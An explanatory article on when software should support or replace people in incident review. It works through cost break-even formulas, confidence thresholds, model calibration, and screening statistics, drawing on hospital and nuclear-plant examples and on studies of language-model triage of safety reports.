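# When Automation Is Justified in Rare, High-Severity Decisions Such as Incident Review

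## How incident review works and what automating it means

In incident review, an organisation receives reports of things that went wrong or nearly did, judges how serious each one is, investigates the serious ones and decides what to correct. Hospitals, airlines, nuclear power plants and drug regulators all run some version of it. Initially sorting reports by seriousness is called screening, and studying a single incident in detail is called investigation. Most reports describe minor matters, but a few describe something that has killed people or soon could.

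Software can support parts of this work by reading, sorting or suggesting while a person still decides, or it can replace that person, in which case the system's own decision takes effect. Which is justified depends on how many cases there are, the consequences of a wrong decision and how rare the serious cases are. People easily confuse these quantities, and a concrete report helps to distinguish them.

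### One report, from submission to closure

*RCA2* (short for "root cause analysis and action"), the National Patient Safety Foundation's 2015 guide to hospital investigations, works through a fictitious close call. An outpatient with lung disease arrives for an MRI scan with an oxygen cylinder. The technician leads the patient into the magnet room, and the magnet pulls the cylinder into its bore, narrowly missing the technician. The technician hits the emergency shutdown, which vents the liquid helium that cools the magnet. Nobody is hurt, but the scanner is out of service for five days.

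*Deficiencies in the Patient Safety Program and Oversight* (VA OIG, 2023) describes how a US veterans' hospital would handle this event. The report covers an inspection of the veterans' hospital in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general. A staff member enters the event in an electronic reporting system. The hospital's patient safety manager reads the entry and decides whether it describes a safety event or close call. If it describes neither, the manager rejects it and the review ends.

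An accepted report gets a score from 1 to 3, based on how bad the outcome was, or could plausibly have been, and how often such an event is likely to happen. *RCA2* reprints a version of the veterans' hospitals' scoring matrix and applies it to the MRI case. The actual harm was moderate, with slight damage and five days' lost income. But the cylinder could easily have struck someone on the head, so the potential harm was catastrophic, and the guide's rule is to score whichever is worse. The hospital expects such an event once in two to five years, which counts as "uncommon". Catastrophic and uncommon together give a 3, which requires a root cause analysis, a full team investigation. Actual harm alone would give a 1 and no analysis, so the decision to investigate this case depends on a judgement about what could have happened.

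The manager then assigns an investigator who knows the area and has seven days to find out what happened. The manager checks the findings and must close the report within 14 days of its submission. The root cause analysis can take up to 45 days. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends assigning it to a team of four to six people who took no part in the event. The team interviews staff, visits the site and builds a timeline.

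In the MRI case, the timeline contains several possible causes. The cylinder looked identical to the MRI-safe ones. The technician was called away halfway through the safety checks to answer a physician's question. The suite was short-staffed and three appointments behind, and the checklist of metal objects did not mention oxygen cylinders. The team has to decide which of these conditions mattered and what would remove them. In one of its causal statements, the team cites the lack of a metal detector at the door. The matching correction is to install detectors at all four magnet rooms, with a named engineer responsible and a due date.

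The hospital's director accepts or refuses the proposal. Someone must then decide whether the correction worked. In this case, staff pass five metal objects, including an oxygen cylinder, by each detector, and every object must set off the alarm. The manager must also tell the person who filed the report what came of it. These rules come from a 2011 handbook and later guidance. According to a separate VA OIG report, a directive with similar language replaced the handbook in March 2023.

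Most of these decisions are checked later. The director can send back a weak correction, and a failed test exposes a bad one. A report rejected at the start gets no such check, because nobody has a reason to look at it again. When the inspectors re-judged a sample of rejected reports from Tuscaloosa, they estimated that the manager had rejected correctly 75 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 66 to 83. The programme there had serious problems, so the figure is not a benchmark for human reviewers in general, but it shows how many reports can be wrongly rejected at this step. The manager's supervisors could not notice the errors because they had no access to the reporting system.

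### Two meanings of "rare"

Case volume is the number of cases a reviewing organisation must decide in a given period. Prevalence is the share of those cases that are serious. People call high-severity decisions rare when either case volume or prevalence is low, and both can be low at the same hospital.

A veterans' hospital must complete at least eight patient safety analyses a year, including root cause analyses. Even if all eight concern serious incidents, making the prevalence 100 percent, the number of cases is tiny. Incident reports are much more numerous. At Tuscaloosa, a small hospital, 230 of the reports that staff filed between June and September 2021 were overdue for closure, and national reporting systems receive hundreds of thousands of reports. Serious cases are a small share of these reports, but they are not few in number.

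Where an organisation runs only a dozen serious investigations a year, replacing reviewers saves little work because little of it is routine. A dozen past cases can also hardly train a system or show that it is reliable, and each investigation is long and unlike the last. These conditions favour supporting the reviewers or leaving the team as it is. Where an organisation handles a large stream of reports, review takes considerable labour and there are thousands of past decisions to learn from, so a system that safely disposed of the plainly minor reports would free reviewers for the rest. The risk is that the system, having seen few examples of serious cases, might miss one without anyone noticing. According to EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the electricity industry's research institute, reports in nuclear plants usually split about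 80, 19 and 1 percent across severity classes.

Both quantities depend partly on human choices. The National Patient Safety Foundation suggests collecting similar close calls, such as falls, and reviewing them as a group every three or six months, which turns many investigations into one. It also estimates that close calls are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they precede. That range comes from a 1931 book on industrial accidents, so it is weak evidence for hospitals, but it is plausible that close calls outnumber harmful events there too. If so, prevalence depends heavily on the definition of "serious". The MRI event, for example, is serious if the definition includes potential harm and minor if it includes only actual harm.

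### The seriousness of a case and the cost of getting it wrong

Error severity is the harm or cost that results when a reviewer decides a case wrongly. It can differ from the seriousness of the case itself, as another of the foundation's examples shows.

A monitor in a surgical intensive care unit fails to sound its alarm when a patient's heart rhythm becomes abnormal. Nurses who happen to be at the bedside see the change, but they do not intervene because the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order, and the patient dies. The disease causes the death, and the silent alarm harms nobody. A reviewer who scored only actual harm would dismiss the report. That would leave a faulty monitor in use, and a later patient who wants resuscitation could die because no nurse is watching when the alarm fails.

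A mistake in reviewing a severe incident can also do little harm. Suppose an infusion pump kills a patient, the manufacturer recalls the model, and the hospital removes every unit within the week. A reviewer who later filed the report under the wrong severity class would add little to the risk for future patients.

Scoring the worse of actual and potential harm catches the silent monitor and brings the severity score closer to error severity. The two still differ, because the consequences of an error depend on facts outside the case, such as whether someone else will notice the fault, how soon it will recur, and whether a correction is already in place. They also depend on the direction of the error, since treating a minor report as serious takes a team several meetings of up to two hours each, plus the interviews between them, while treating a serious one as minor can lead to a death. A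 decision about automation should therefore depend on error severity, which a severity score only roughly approximates.

### Four stages of a task and ten levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting). A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so the choice between supporting people and replacing them doesn't have to be made for a whole job at once.

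*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) sets out a scale of automation from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself, and the levels differ only in what it tells people afterwards, until at level 10 it ignores them. The line between support and replacement falls between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 a busy reviewer who does nothing has let the system decide.

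Applied to the screening of the MRI report, the stages look like this:

| Stage | In the MRI report | Support | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Gathering the entry and earlier reports of metal in the magnet room | The system finds related reports and the manager can search further | The system alone selects what counts as relevant |
| Analysing | Estimating the worst plausible outcome and its frequency | The system drafts both estimates, with reasons | The system's estimates go straight into the matrix |
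| Deciding | Accepting the report and scoring it | The system proposes a 3 and the manager confirms or changes it | The system sets the score |
| Acting | Opening an investigation, or closing the report | The system prepares the assignment for approval | The system assigns the investigator or closes the report |

A hospital can choose a different level of automation for each stage. It might let a system gather related reports unaided, have it propose a score, and let it open investigations but never close a report, since a needless investigation wastes hours and a wrongful closure may do far more harm. Investigation has the same four stages. According to the *High Reliability Newsletter* (2026), the new version of the reporting system shared by US military and veterans' hospitals has modules that guide clinical teams through a standard root cause analysis of high-scoring events. This counts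 as support because the software supplies the structure and the team reaches the conclusions.

The stages are less separate in practice than in the table. If a system summarises the MRI report and leaves out that the cylinder flew past the technician, the manager will score the incident only as damage to the scanner. The omission will have determined the score, even though a person formally made the decision.

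Some steps in incident review suit a machine better than others. Cummings sorts tasks using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between practised skills, following rules, and reasoning from knowledge. Reading a score off the matrix is following a rule, which a simple program can do. Judging that a flying cylinder could plausibly have killed someone requires knowing what loose metal does near a magnet. Cummings favours machines where uncertainty is low and people where it is high. The article was published in 2014, before language models could read a free-text report and reason about it, so its view of what computers can do is dated. It is still sensible to start by asking how much uncertainty each step involves.

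Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do as well as taking work from them. A simple count of saved hours misses this change. A manager who used to read every report and now checks a machine's scores has a different job, and may be worse at it. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore judge a design first by its effects on people, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the reliability of the system and the consequences of its decisions.

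Researchers dispute how well such models predict behaviour. Cummings reports that critics have faulted the scales for dividing work between person and computer and neglecting what the two could do together. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is therefore safer to use the stages and levels to describe which part of a review a system has taken over than to predict how the remaining reviewers will perform.

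### Counting the errors

Whoever does the screening, person or machine, can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a serious case judged not serious, or a false negative. A false alarm is a minor case judged serious, or a false positive. Take 100 invented reports, of which 5 are serious, so that prevalence is 5 percent:

| | Flagged as serious | Passed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reports | 4 | 1 (miss) | 5 |
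| Minor reports | 19 (false alarms) | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of serious cases that the screener flags, here 4 of 5, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of minor cases that it leaves unflagged, here 76 of 95, also 80 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are serious, here 4 of 23, or about 17 percent. A reviewer will therefore find roughly five minor cases for every serious one among those flagged, even though the screener classifies 80 percent of each kind correctly.

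Overall accuracy, the share of all reports judged correctly, doesn't show how many serious cases a screener misses, which is the error that matters most. This screener judges 80 of the 100 reports correctly, while one that flagged nothing would judge 95 correctly and miss every serious case.

The 75 percent from Tuscaloosa is the share of rejected reports that the manager was right to reject, which differs from all of these measures. The equivalent in the table is 76 of the 77 reports passed over. The Tuscaloosa figure also concerns whether a report described any safety event, serious or not. The inspectors could not calculate the manager's sensitivity from a sample of rejected reports alone. They would also have needed the number of genuine safety events that the manager accepted.

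## How case volume and the cost of errors set the break-even point

A system that reviews reports is worth its price if it saves more in a year than it costs. The saving comes from the staff time it frees and from any change in the losses that wrong decisions cause. Both amounts grow with the number of cases.

Suppose an organisation decides N cases a year. Human review costs h per case, reviewers get a share e_h of the cases wrong, and each error causes an average loss of L. The yearly cost is then N(h + e_h L). An automated system has a fixed cost of F a year, for licences, maintenance and a share of the purchase price. It also has a running cost of m per case and an error rate of e_m, so its yearly cost is F + N(m + e_m L). Automation is cheaper when

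N[(h − m) + (e_h − e_m)L] > F

The square brackets contain the saving per case. Dividing F by that saving gives the break-even volume, the number of cases a year at which both methods cost the same. If the machine's extra errors cost more than the labour it saves, the saving is negative and automation does not break even at any volume.

### One nuclear plant's costs

EPRI's 2022 guide gives figures for a nuclear plant at a company identified as Utility D. Staff file about 9,000 reports a year. A group of five or six people meets four times a week to screen them, with input from another 20 to 30. The work costs $1.01 million a year, or about $112 a report. The plant adopted a system built on IBM's Watson software for $250,000 initially and $125,000 a year after that.

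If the system errs as often as the staff and its running cost per report is negligible, it breaks even at $125,000 divided by $112, or about 1,100 reports a year. The plant handles eight times as many. But suppose the machine errs one percentage point more often and an error costs $10,000. The extra errors then cost $100 per report on average, which leaves $12 of the $112 saving. The break-even volume rises above 10,000, and the plant would lose money. Other assumptions move the result less:

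| Assumption | Saving per report | Fixed cost a year | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates, negligible running cost | $112 | $125,000 | about 1,100 |
| Same, with the initial $250,000 spread over five years | $112 | $175,000 | about 1,600 |
| System saves only 58 percent of the labour | $65 | $125,000 | about 1,900 |
| Machine errs one point less often, at $10,000 an error | $212 | $125,000 | about 600 |
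| Machine errs one point more often, at $10,000 an error | $12 | $125,000 | just over 10,000 |
| Machine errs one point more often, at $12,000 an error | −$8 | $125,000 | none is enough |

The 58 percent comes from Idaho National Laboratory (2024), which estimated that AI could save $0.88 million of the $1.53 million that a reactor unit spends each year on screening in its work management process. That process handles maintenance work rather than incident reports, so the comparison is rough. EPRI's guide gives a more optimistic estimate of about $13 to screen a report with the Watson system. But the yearly fee alone, spread over 9,000 reports, comes to almost $14 per report, so the estimate seems to exclude the cost of the staff who still check the system's output.

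The optimism may reflect a commercial interest. Nuclearn, which sells this kind of automation, prepared the guide under contract to EPRI. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* reports that Nuclearn's first product was software for nuclear corrective action programmes, the process the guide recommends automating. The guide lists J. Vincent as one of its two principal investigators, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear* identifies Jerrold Vincent as Nuclearn's co-founder and finance chief.

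Some results in the guide count against full replacement. After extra training, Utility D's system got the priority right in 96.9 percent of reports and the severity right in 83.1 percent. Nuclearn puts human accuracy at 95 to 99 percent on most decisions, an estimate it calls anecdotal. If those figures are comparable, the system gets severity wrong 12 to 16 percentage points more often than the staff. Letting it set severity alone would save money only if the average error cost less than about $600 to $800. An error that puts a report in the wrong queue for a day might cost that little, but one that leaves a faulty safety valve in service could cost far more. These figures better support what the plant did, which was to have the system give recommendations to its screening group.

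### Which reports a system may decide alone

An organisation can also automate some reports and leave the rest to people. Many systems give each answer an estimated probability of being right, so the organisation can set a confidence threshold and let the system decide a case alone only when the probability is above it.

Let V be the value of automating a report correctly, which is mostly the labour saved, and let C be the net cost of automating one wrongly. If the system is right with probability p, automating the report is worth pV − (1 − p)C on average. That is positive when

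p > C/(V + C)

In EPRI's example, a correct decision gains $100 (V) and a wrong one costs $2,400 (C), so the threshold is 96 percent. Among 100 reports at that confidence, the 96 correct decisions gain $9,600 and the four wrong ones cost $9,600. At 95 percent, the gain is $9,500 and the cost is $12,000. If C is $1 million instead, the threshold rises to about 99.99 percent, which allows one error in 10,000 reports.

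This reasoning is much older than Nuclearn's guide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *The threshold model revisited* describes a similar rule in medicine, from Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, that gives the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. A reader who distrusts the guide's dollar figures can therefore still use its formula.

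The confidence threshold should depend on which error the system might make. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that a single threshold cannot reflect different costs for misses and false alarms. If a needless investigation wastes $10,000 of staff time, a miss costs $1 million, and the system saves $100 a report, it needs 99 percent confidence to open an investigation and 99.99 percent to close a report.

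EPRI's formula also leaves out human error, which Lonkar (2026) includes in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. Under Lonkar's rule, a person should review a case only if the system's probability of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the reviewer's own error rate, c the cost of review and L the loss from an error. If the reviewer is perfect, r is zero and the rule matches EPRI's. Nuclearn's anecdotal error rate for people on highly important fields is 1 to 2 percent. At 2 percent, the threshold for a million-dollar error falls from 99.99 percent to about 98 percent, which allows the system to err about 200 times as often. That threshold is probably too low, because the relevant r is the reviewers' error rate on the reports where the system is most confident, and people may find many of those easy too. In that case, the right threshold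 lies between the two figures.

Screening one report can also involve many decisions, such as its severity, its owner and the work it requires. If a system fills in each field with 95 percent accuracy and the errors are independent, it gets three fields all right in 86 percent of reports and ten fields all right in only about 60 percent. Utility D's system was 96.9 percent accurate on one field and 83.1 percent accurate on another. With independent errors, it would get both right in 80.5 percent of reports, close to the actual 80.0 percent. To get all ten fields right in 95 percent of reports, a system would need about 99.5 percent accuracy on each. Since a wrong owner costs much less than a wrong severity, it makes sense to estimate the cost of each field's errors separately.

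### Few cases and expensive errors

An organisation with few cases has little labour to save, but automation can still be justified if errors are expensive enough. For example, if an organisation runs 20 investigations a year and a wrong conclusion costs $5 million on average, a system that lowered the error rate by one percentage point would be worth 20 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $1 million a year. If each investigation took $20,000 of staff time, eliminating all of that labour would save only $400,000 a year.

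A system with an error rate one percentage point higher would instead cost an extra $1 million a year. With 20 cases a year, a difference of one percentage point amounts to one error every five years, so the organisation could hardly tell from its own record whether it had bought the better system or the worse one.

The organisation also gains the $1 million without replacing anyone if software lowers the team's error rate by helping it notice a cause it would have overlooked. The break-even rule covers this case if e_m stands for the error rate of the people and the system together, and m for their combined cost per case. When errors cost this much more than labour, the organisation should choose the arrangement that makes the fewest errors, even if it saves no staff time.

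### Objections to the rule

An average loss doesn't show whether any of the harm is irreversible. The rule treats one loss of $5 million as equal to 500 losses of $10,000, but a hospital can recover from the small losses and cannot undo a death. Similarly, Lonkar proves that a system can have a higher weighted average quality score and still do worse on the one critical measure. Lonkar proposes setting a maximum rate for critical errors first. A system that exceeds it may not decide alone, however much labour it would save, and cost matters only in choosing among systems that pass. The objection therefore supports adding a limit to the rule. The limit should apply to people too, because keeping human reviewers who miss more serious reports than a system would leads to more irreversible harm.

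Other losses, such as a regulator's trust or a patient's suffering, are hard to price. Lonkar recommends expressing losses in money only where evidence supports the estimate, and otherwise reporting how often errors occur in each severity class. An organisation can still use the break-even rule by solving it for L. At Utility D, a machine that errs one percentage point more often saves money only if an average error costs less than about $9,800. Managers then have to judge only whether their average error costs more or less than that. If the machine is cheaper and also errs less often, they don't need L at all. Any threshold implies a price for an error, even if managers never state one. For example, a plant that saves $100 per correct decision and sets the threshold at 99 percent is acting as if an error cost $9,900.

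A more practical difficulty is that the confidence threshold works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that it is right 96 percent of the time when it gives 96 percent confidence. EPRI's guide warns that these probabilities are almost always miscalibrated, and recent language models differ widely in calibration. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model gave about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time, while Anthropic's was much closer to calibrated. In the authorship-identification tests of *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43 percent confidence and 5 percent accuracy. Buying the best or latest model does not guarantee good calibration. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not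 the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated.

A badly calibrated probability can still help sort cases. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's predictions with its results on 87 open conjectures in mathematics. The model gave itself a 62 percent chance on average and solved 10 percent. But it solved 24 percent of the problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, and 7 percent of the others. An organisation can therefore use a model's stated confidence to rank its reports and measure the error rate separately.

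Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, develops such a method for screening payments. People re-check a random sample of the cases that the system decided alone. The system may keep deciding cases in a given score range only while a cautious upper estimate of its error rate in that range stays below a limit. In one example, 85 errors in 6,643 audited cases gave an upper estimate of 1.9 percent, just under the 2 percent limit.

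Audits use up some of the labour that automation saves. In Deng's simulations on e-commerce payments, when the audit rate was 5 percent, people reviewed 27 percent of all cases because there was too little evidence to let the system decide more. At an audit rate of 10 percent they reviewed 23 percent, and at 30 percent they reviewed 38 percent, because the audits themselves took up much of the time. At Utility D, auditing a tenth of the automated reports would add about $11 to m, which hardly changes the break-even volume.

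The method suits moderate losses better than severe ones. When Deng tightened the limit from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the share of payments the system could decide alone fell from 84 percent to zero. A million-dollar error requires an even stricter limit, unless the reviewers' own errors justify a looser one. Deng also proves that past audits provide no guarantee about today's error rate unless the organisation assumes a bound on how fast conditions change.

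An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors occur one at a time or in batches. A faulty system can repeat the same mistake on every report that triggers it, while different people tend to make different mistakes. In an example from EPRI's guide, a plant renames its "Mechanical Maintenance B" department "Valve Maintenance One", and the new name alone can disrupt the system's predictions for many reports.

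Repeating the same error is particularly harmful in incident review, where a recurring fault often produces several reports, each a chance to catch it. If different reviewers independently miss 10 percent of serious reports, three reports of the same fault all get past them one time in 1,000. A system with a blind spot for that fault may miss all three. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore looks beyond each model's average error rate to the probability that all the models fail together. Adding a second model helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In a study that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes, a majority vote among programs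 written by five models gave less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

A repeated fault can also cause damage before anyone reacts. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use the case to illustrate a formula for expected loss. They multiply the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm.

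Srivastava and Sah's worked example is an invented lender that decides 1,000 loan applications a month. Failures occur in 3 percent of decisions, and each one that takes effect costs $50,000. With minimal oversight, 85 percent of failures take effect, costing $1.275 million a month. With human review, 15 percent do, costing $225,000. Srivastava and Sah chose these percentages for illustration and leave empirical testing to later work, so the example is weak evidence of how much oversight helps. It does show a gap in the break-even rule, which uses the same L for people and machines. The lender's average loss per failure is $42,500 with minimal oversight and $7,500 with review, so automation adds $1,050 in losses per application even at equal error rates. An organisation that removes a human check should therefore re-estimate L.

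Incident review usually allows more time than trading does, because a wrongly closed report causes harm only when the fault recurs. Machine errors are also easier to trace than human ones. Once someone finds a flaw in the automated system, the organisation can list and reopen every report it affected, if it has logged which version and settings decided each report, as EPRI's guide recommends.

The remaining risk belongs in the fixed cost, F. Suppose a fault of this kind occurs once in ten years, affects 500 reports before anyone notices, and costs $2,000 per report. That adds $100,000 a year to Utility D's fixed cost and raises the break-even volume from about 1,100 reports to 2,000. If the fault affected 5,000 reports, the break-even volume would be about 10,000, more than the plant handles in a year.

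## Finding a few serious cases among many reports

The break-even rule uses a single error rate and a single average loss. That is too coarse for screening, because most reports are minor and the errors that matter most involve the few serious ones. When serious cases are rare, a system can judge nearly every report correctly and most of its alarms can still be false.

### A good screen on a national stream of reports

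NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) counts the incidents recorded in England's health service from January to March 2026. Of the 739,846 incidents graded for physical harm, 3,611 were severe and 4,126 fatal, so about 1 percent were serious.

Suppose a screening system has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. On these incidents it would produce the following results:

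| | Flagged | Passed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal | 6,963 | 774 (misses) | 7,737 |
| Less serious | 73,211 (false alarms) | 658,898 | 732,109 |
| Total | 80,174 | 659,672 | 739,846 |

Fewer than 9 percent of the flagged incidents are serious. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

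With a prevalence of 1.05 percent, the positive predictive value is 0.0094 ÷ (0.0094 + 0.0990), or about 0.087. The screen is nine times as likely to flag a serious incident as a minor one, but there are about 95 minor incidents for every serious one, so flagged minor incidents outnumber flagged serious ones by more than ten to one. The same screen would have a positive predictive value of 90 percent if half the incidents were serious, 50 percent if a tenth were, and less than 1 percent if one in a thousand were.

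At low prevalence, specificity affects the screen's positive predictive value much more than sensitivity does. If the screen caught every serious incident, the value would rise only to 9.6 percent. If sensitivity stayed at 90 percent and specificity rose to 99 percent, the value would rise to 49 percent.

The example assumes the recorded grades are correct, although NHS England says the people who record incidents can find it hard to grade harm. The grades also cover only actual physical harm, so they leave out close calls like the flying oxygen cylinder.

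Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged report. If a person reads it, the screen has cut the reading from 740,000 reports to 80,000 and raised the share of serious ones from one in 96 to about one in 12. That helps, although people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. If each flag automatically opened an investigation, the health service would start more than 73,000 unnecessary investigations in three months. The screen also missed 774 serious incidents, about one in every 850 unflagged reports, and anyone searching for them by hand would have to read almost all of those reports.

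Overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the 100 invented reports, because a system that flagged nothing would be right about 99 percent of the time. A vendor's claim of 99 percent accuracy on such a stream of reports is therefore useless without the system's sensitivity.

### Trading misses for workload

Most screening systems score each report and flag those above an alert threshold, which the organisation chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more serious reports but also sends reviewers more minor ones. As with confidence thresholds, the right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

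Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, using 101,239 reports from a Canadian hospital system, 1 percent of which were high-severity. They trained a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, to rank reports by severity, and tested it on about 20,000 of them, roughly 200 of which were high-severity. For comparison, they also ranked the reports by the severity grade staff had chosen when filing them.

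| Reports read, from the top of the list | High-severity share of those read: model | Same, by the reporter's grade | Share of all high-severity reports found: model | Same, by the reporter's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 38% | 24% | 8% |
| 100 | 95% | 28% | 46% | 13% |
| 200 | 81% | 24% | 77% | 21% |

A specialist who read only the top 1 percent of the model's list would find 77 percent of the high-severity reports, and four out of five reports read would be high-severity. This approach produces far fewer false alarms than the hypothetical 90 percent screen. It shows that a screen can have a high positive predictive value even when prevalence is low, although this requires a specificity of about 99.8 percent.

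Stopping at 200 reports still leaves 23 percent of the severe ones unread. At NHS volumes, the same rates would produce about 1,800 misses and 1,400 false alarms, compared with 774 misses and 73,000 false alarms for the hypothetical screen. The hypothetical screen would be the better choice if a miss did more than about 70 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet when a false alarm only takes the time to read a report and a miss can lead to a death. Reviewers using Chen's model could also read past the first 200 reports on its list, which makes sense when misses are so harmful.

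### One radiation-oncology model at home and abroad

The Canadian model was trained on and applied to reports from only one hospital system. In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model is applied to reports from a different source than the one it was trained on. They used two sets of reports from radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation.

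The larger set held 7,094 reports that one American department collected from 2012 to 2020. A weekly panel of physicists, physicians, therapists and treatment planners had scored each report from 0 to 4. The researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as high-severity, and 15.6 percent of the reports had one of those scores. The smaller set held 571 reports with severity labels from SAFRON, a database that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs for more than 50 centres worldwide. The researchers counted every grade above "minor" as high-severity, and 34.2 percent of these reports qualified.

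The researchers compared two types of model. A support vector machine, an older method, classified each report by its words, ignoring their order. BlueBERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, took word order into account and had already been trained on medical abstracts and hospital notes. They measured both models by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high-severity report above a randomly chosen low-severity one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

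| Model and training | American department's reports | SAFRON reports |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, trained on the department's reports | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| BlueBERT, trained on the department's reports | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| BlueBERT, trained on the department's reports and then on SAFRON's | 0.79 | 0.78 |

On reports from the department where the models were trained, the support vector machine did as well as BlueBERT, the language model. On SAFRON's reports, both were close to chance, with the support vector machine slightly below it. The two sets of reports differed in vocabulary, equipment and how they defined severity, and the models had partly learned patterns specific to one department. Further training on about 340 SAFRON reports raised BlueBERT's score to 0.78. A hospital that buys a screening model should therefore expect to label some of its own reports before the model is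 useful.

Beidler and colleagues then set the retrained model's threshold at two alert rates (the share of all reports it flags). The SAFRON test set had 115 reports, 39 of them high-severity. At a 20 percent alert rate, the model caught 18 of the 39 and raised 5 false alarms. At 50 percent, it caught 31 and raised 27 false alarms. The higher rate therefore caught 13 more high-severity reports but added 22 false alarms, and the model still missed 8 high-severity reports even though people would be reading half of all reports.

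The positive predictive values were 78 and 53 percent, much higher than in the NHS example, mostly because serious cases were more prevalent. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity on a stream where 1 percent of reports were serious, Bayes' rule implies that its positive predictive value would be about 7 percent at the stricter threshold and 2 percent at the looser one. Studies often use datasets with an unusually large share of serious cases, so their predictive values do not carry over to an ordinary stream.

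Beidler and colleagues also compared the models with people. In an earlier study, 26 employees of the American department had scored 59 reports that researchers had rewritten for clarity. Measured against the panel's scores, the employees' 709 ratings had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the support vector machine, 0.76 for BlueBERT and 0.74 for the retrained BlueBERT. With only 59 reports, these differences could be due to chance, and the rewritten reports were easier to read than those staff file. The models seem to have predicted the panel's score about as well as a typical employee did.

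### When the graders disagree

That comparison treats the panel's score as correct. But when the employees scored the same reports, their agreement was only 0.376 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their scores varied with their profession and with whether they took part in quality meetings.

Some of this disagreement arises because the reports leave out details needed to judge severity. One of the department's reports says that staff used the wrong headrest for one treatment session, leaving the patient badly positioned. Beidler and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether this deserves a 2 (low severity) or a 3 (high severity) without knowing which part of the body was treated and how many sessions were planned. A machine reading the report would lack the same information.

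Similar disagreement appears elsewhere. Liang and Gong cite studies that found moderate to poor agreement on the harm scale widely used in American hospitals. Two experts graded the harm in ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), part of a project that classifies accidents and abuses involving AI. Their agreement was 0.31 on another measure that corrects for chance.

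When harm is rare, a high rate of agreement between reviewers can be mostly due to chance. According to *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners who reviewed 3,447 cases agreed 92.9 percent of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12. Those two figures imply that reviewers who answered at random, but said "no harm" as often as these did, would have agreed about 92 percent of the time, almost as often as the doctors.

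When reviewers agree only weakly, the "correct" answer is one group's consensus, and another competent group might have reached a different one. So when a model's output conflicts with a label, the label may be wrong. Weak agreement also limits how well any model can appear to perform, since no model can predict the arbitrary part of a score.

Grading errors matter much more when serious reports are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 reports are serious, and graders recognise all of those but also mark 1 percent of the rest as serious, they add 990 wrong labels. A flawless screen would not flag those 990, so it would appear to miss about half of the serious reports. Its developers might then spend months training it to repeat the graders' mistakes.

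Missed serious cases are harder to detect than false alarms. In the Canadian data, a committee had judged only 2,675 of the 101,239 reports, and Chen and colleagues counted all the others as not severe. They acknowledge that some may have been severe and that the model may partly have learned which reports specialists tend to escalate. Some evidence suggests it learned more than that. Of the reports the committee had judged, 39 percent were high-severity, compared with 86 percent of the 200 that the model ranked highest among them. But if specialists have always overlooked a certain kind of serious event, a model trained on their decisions will probably overlook it too, and the test will score those misses as correct.

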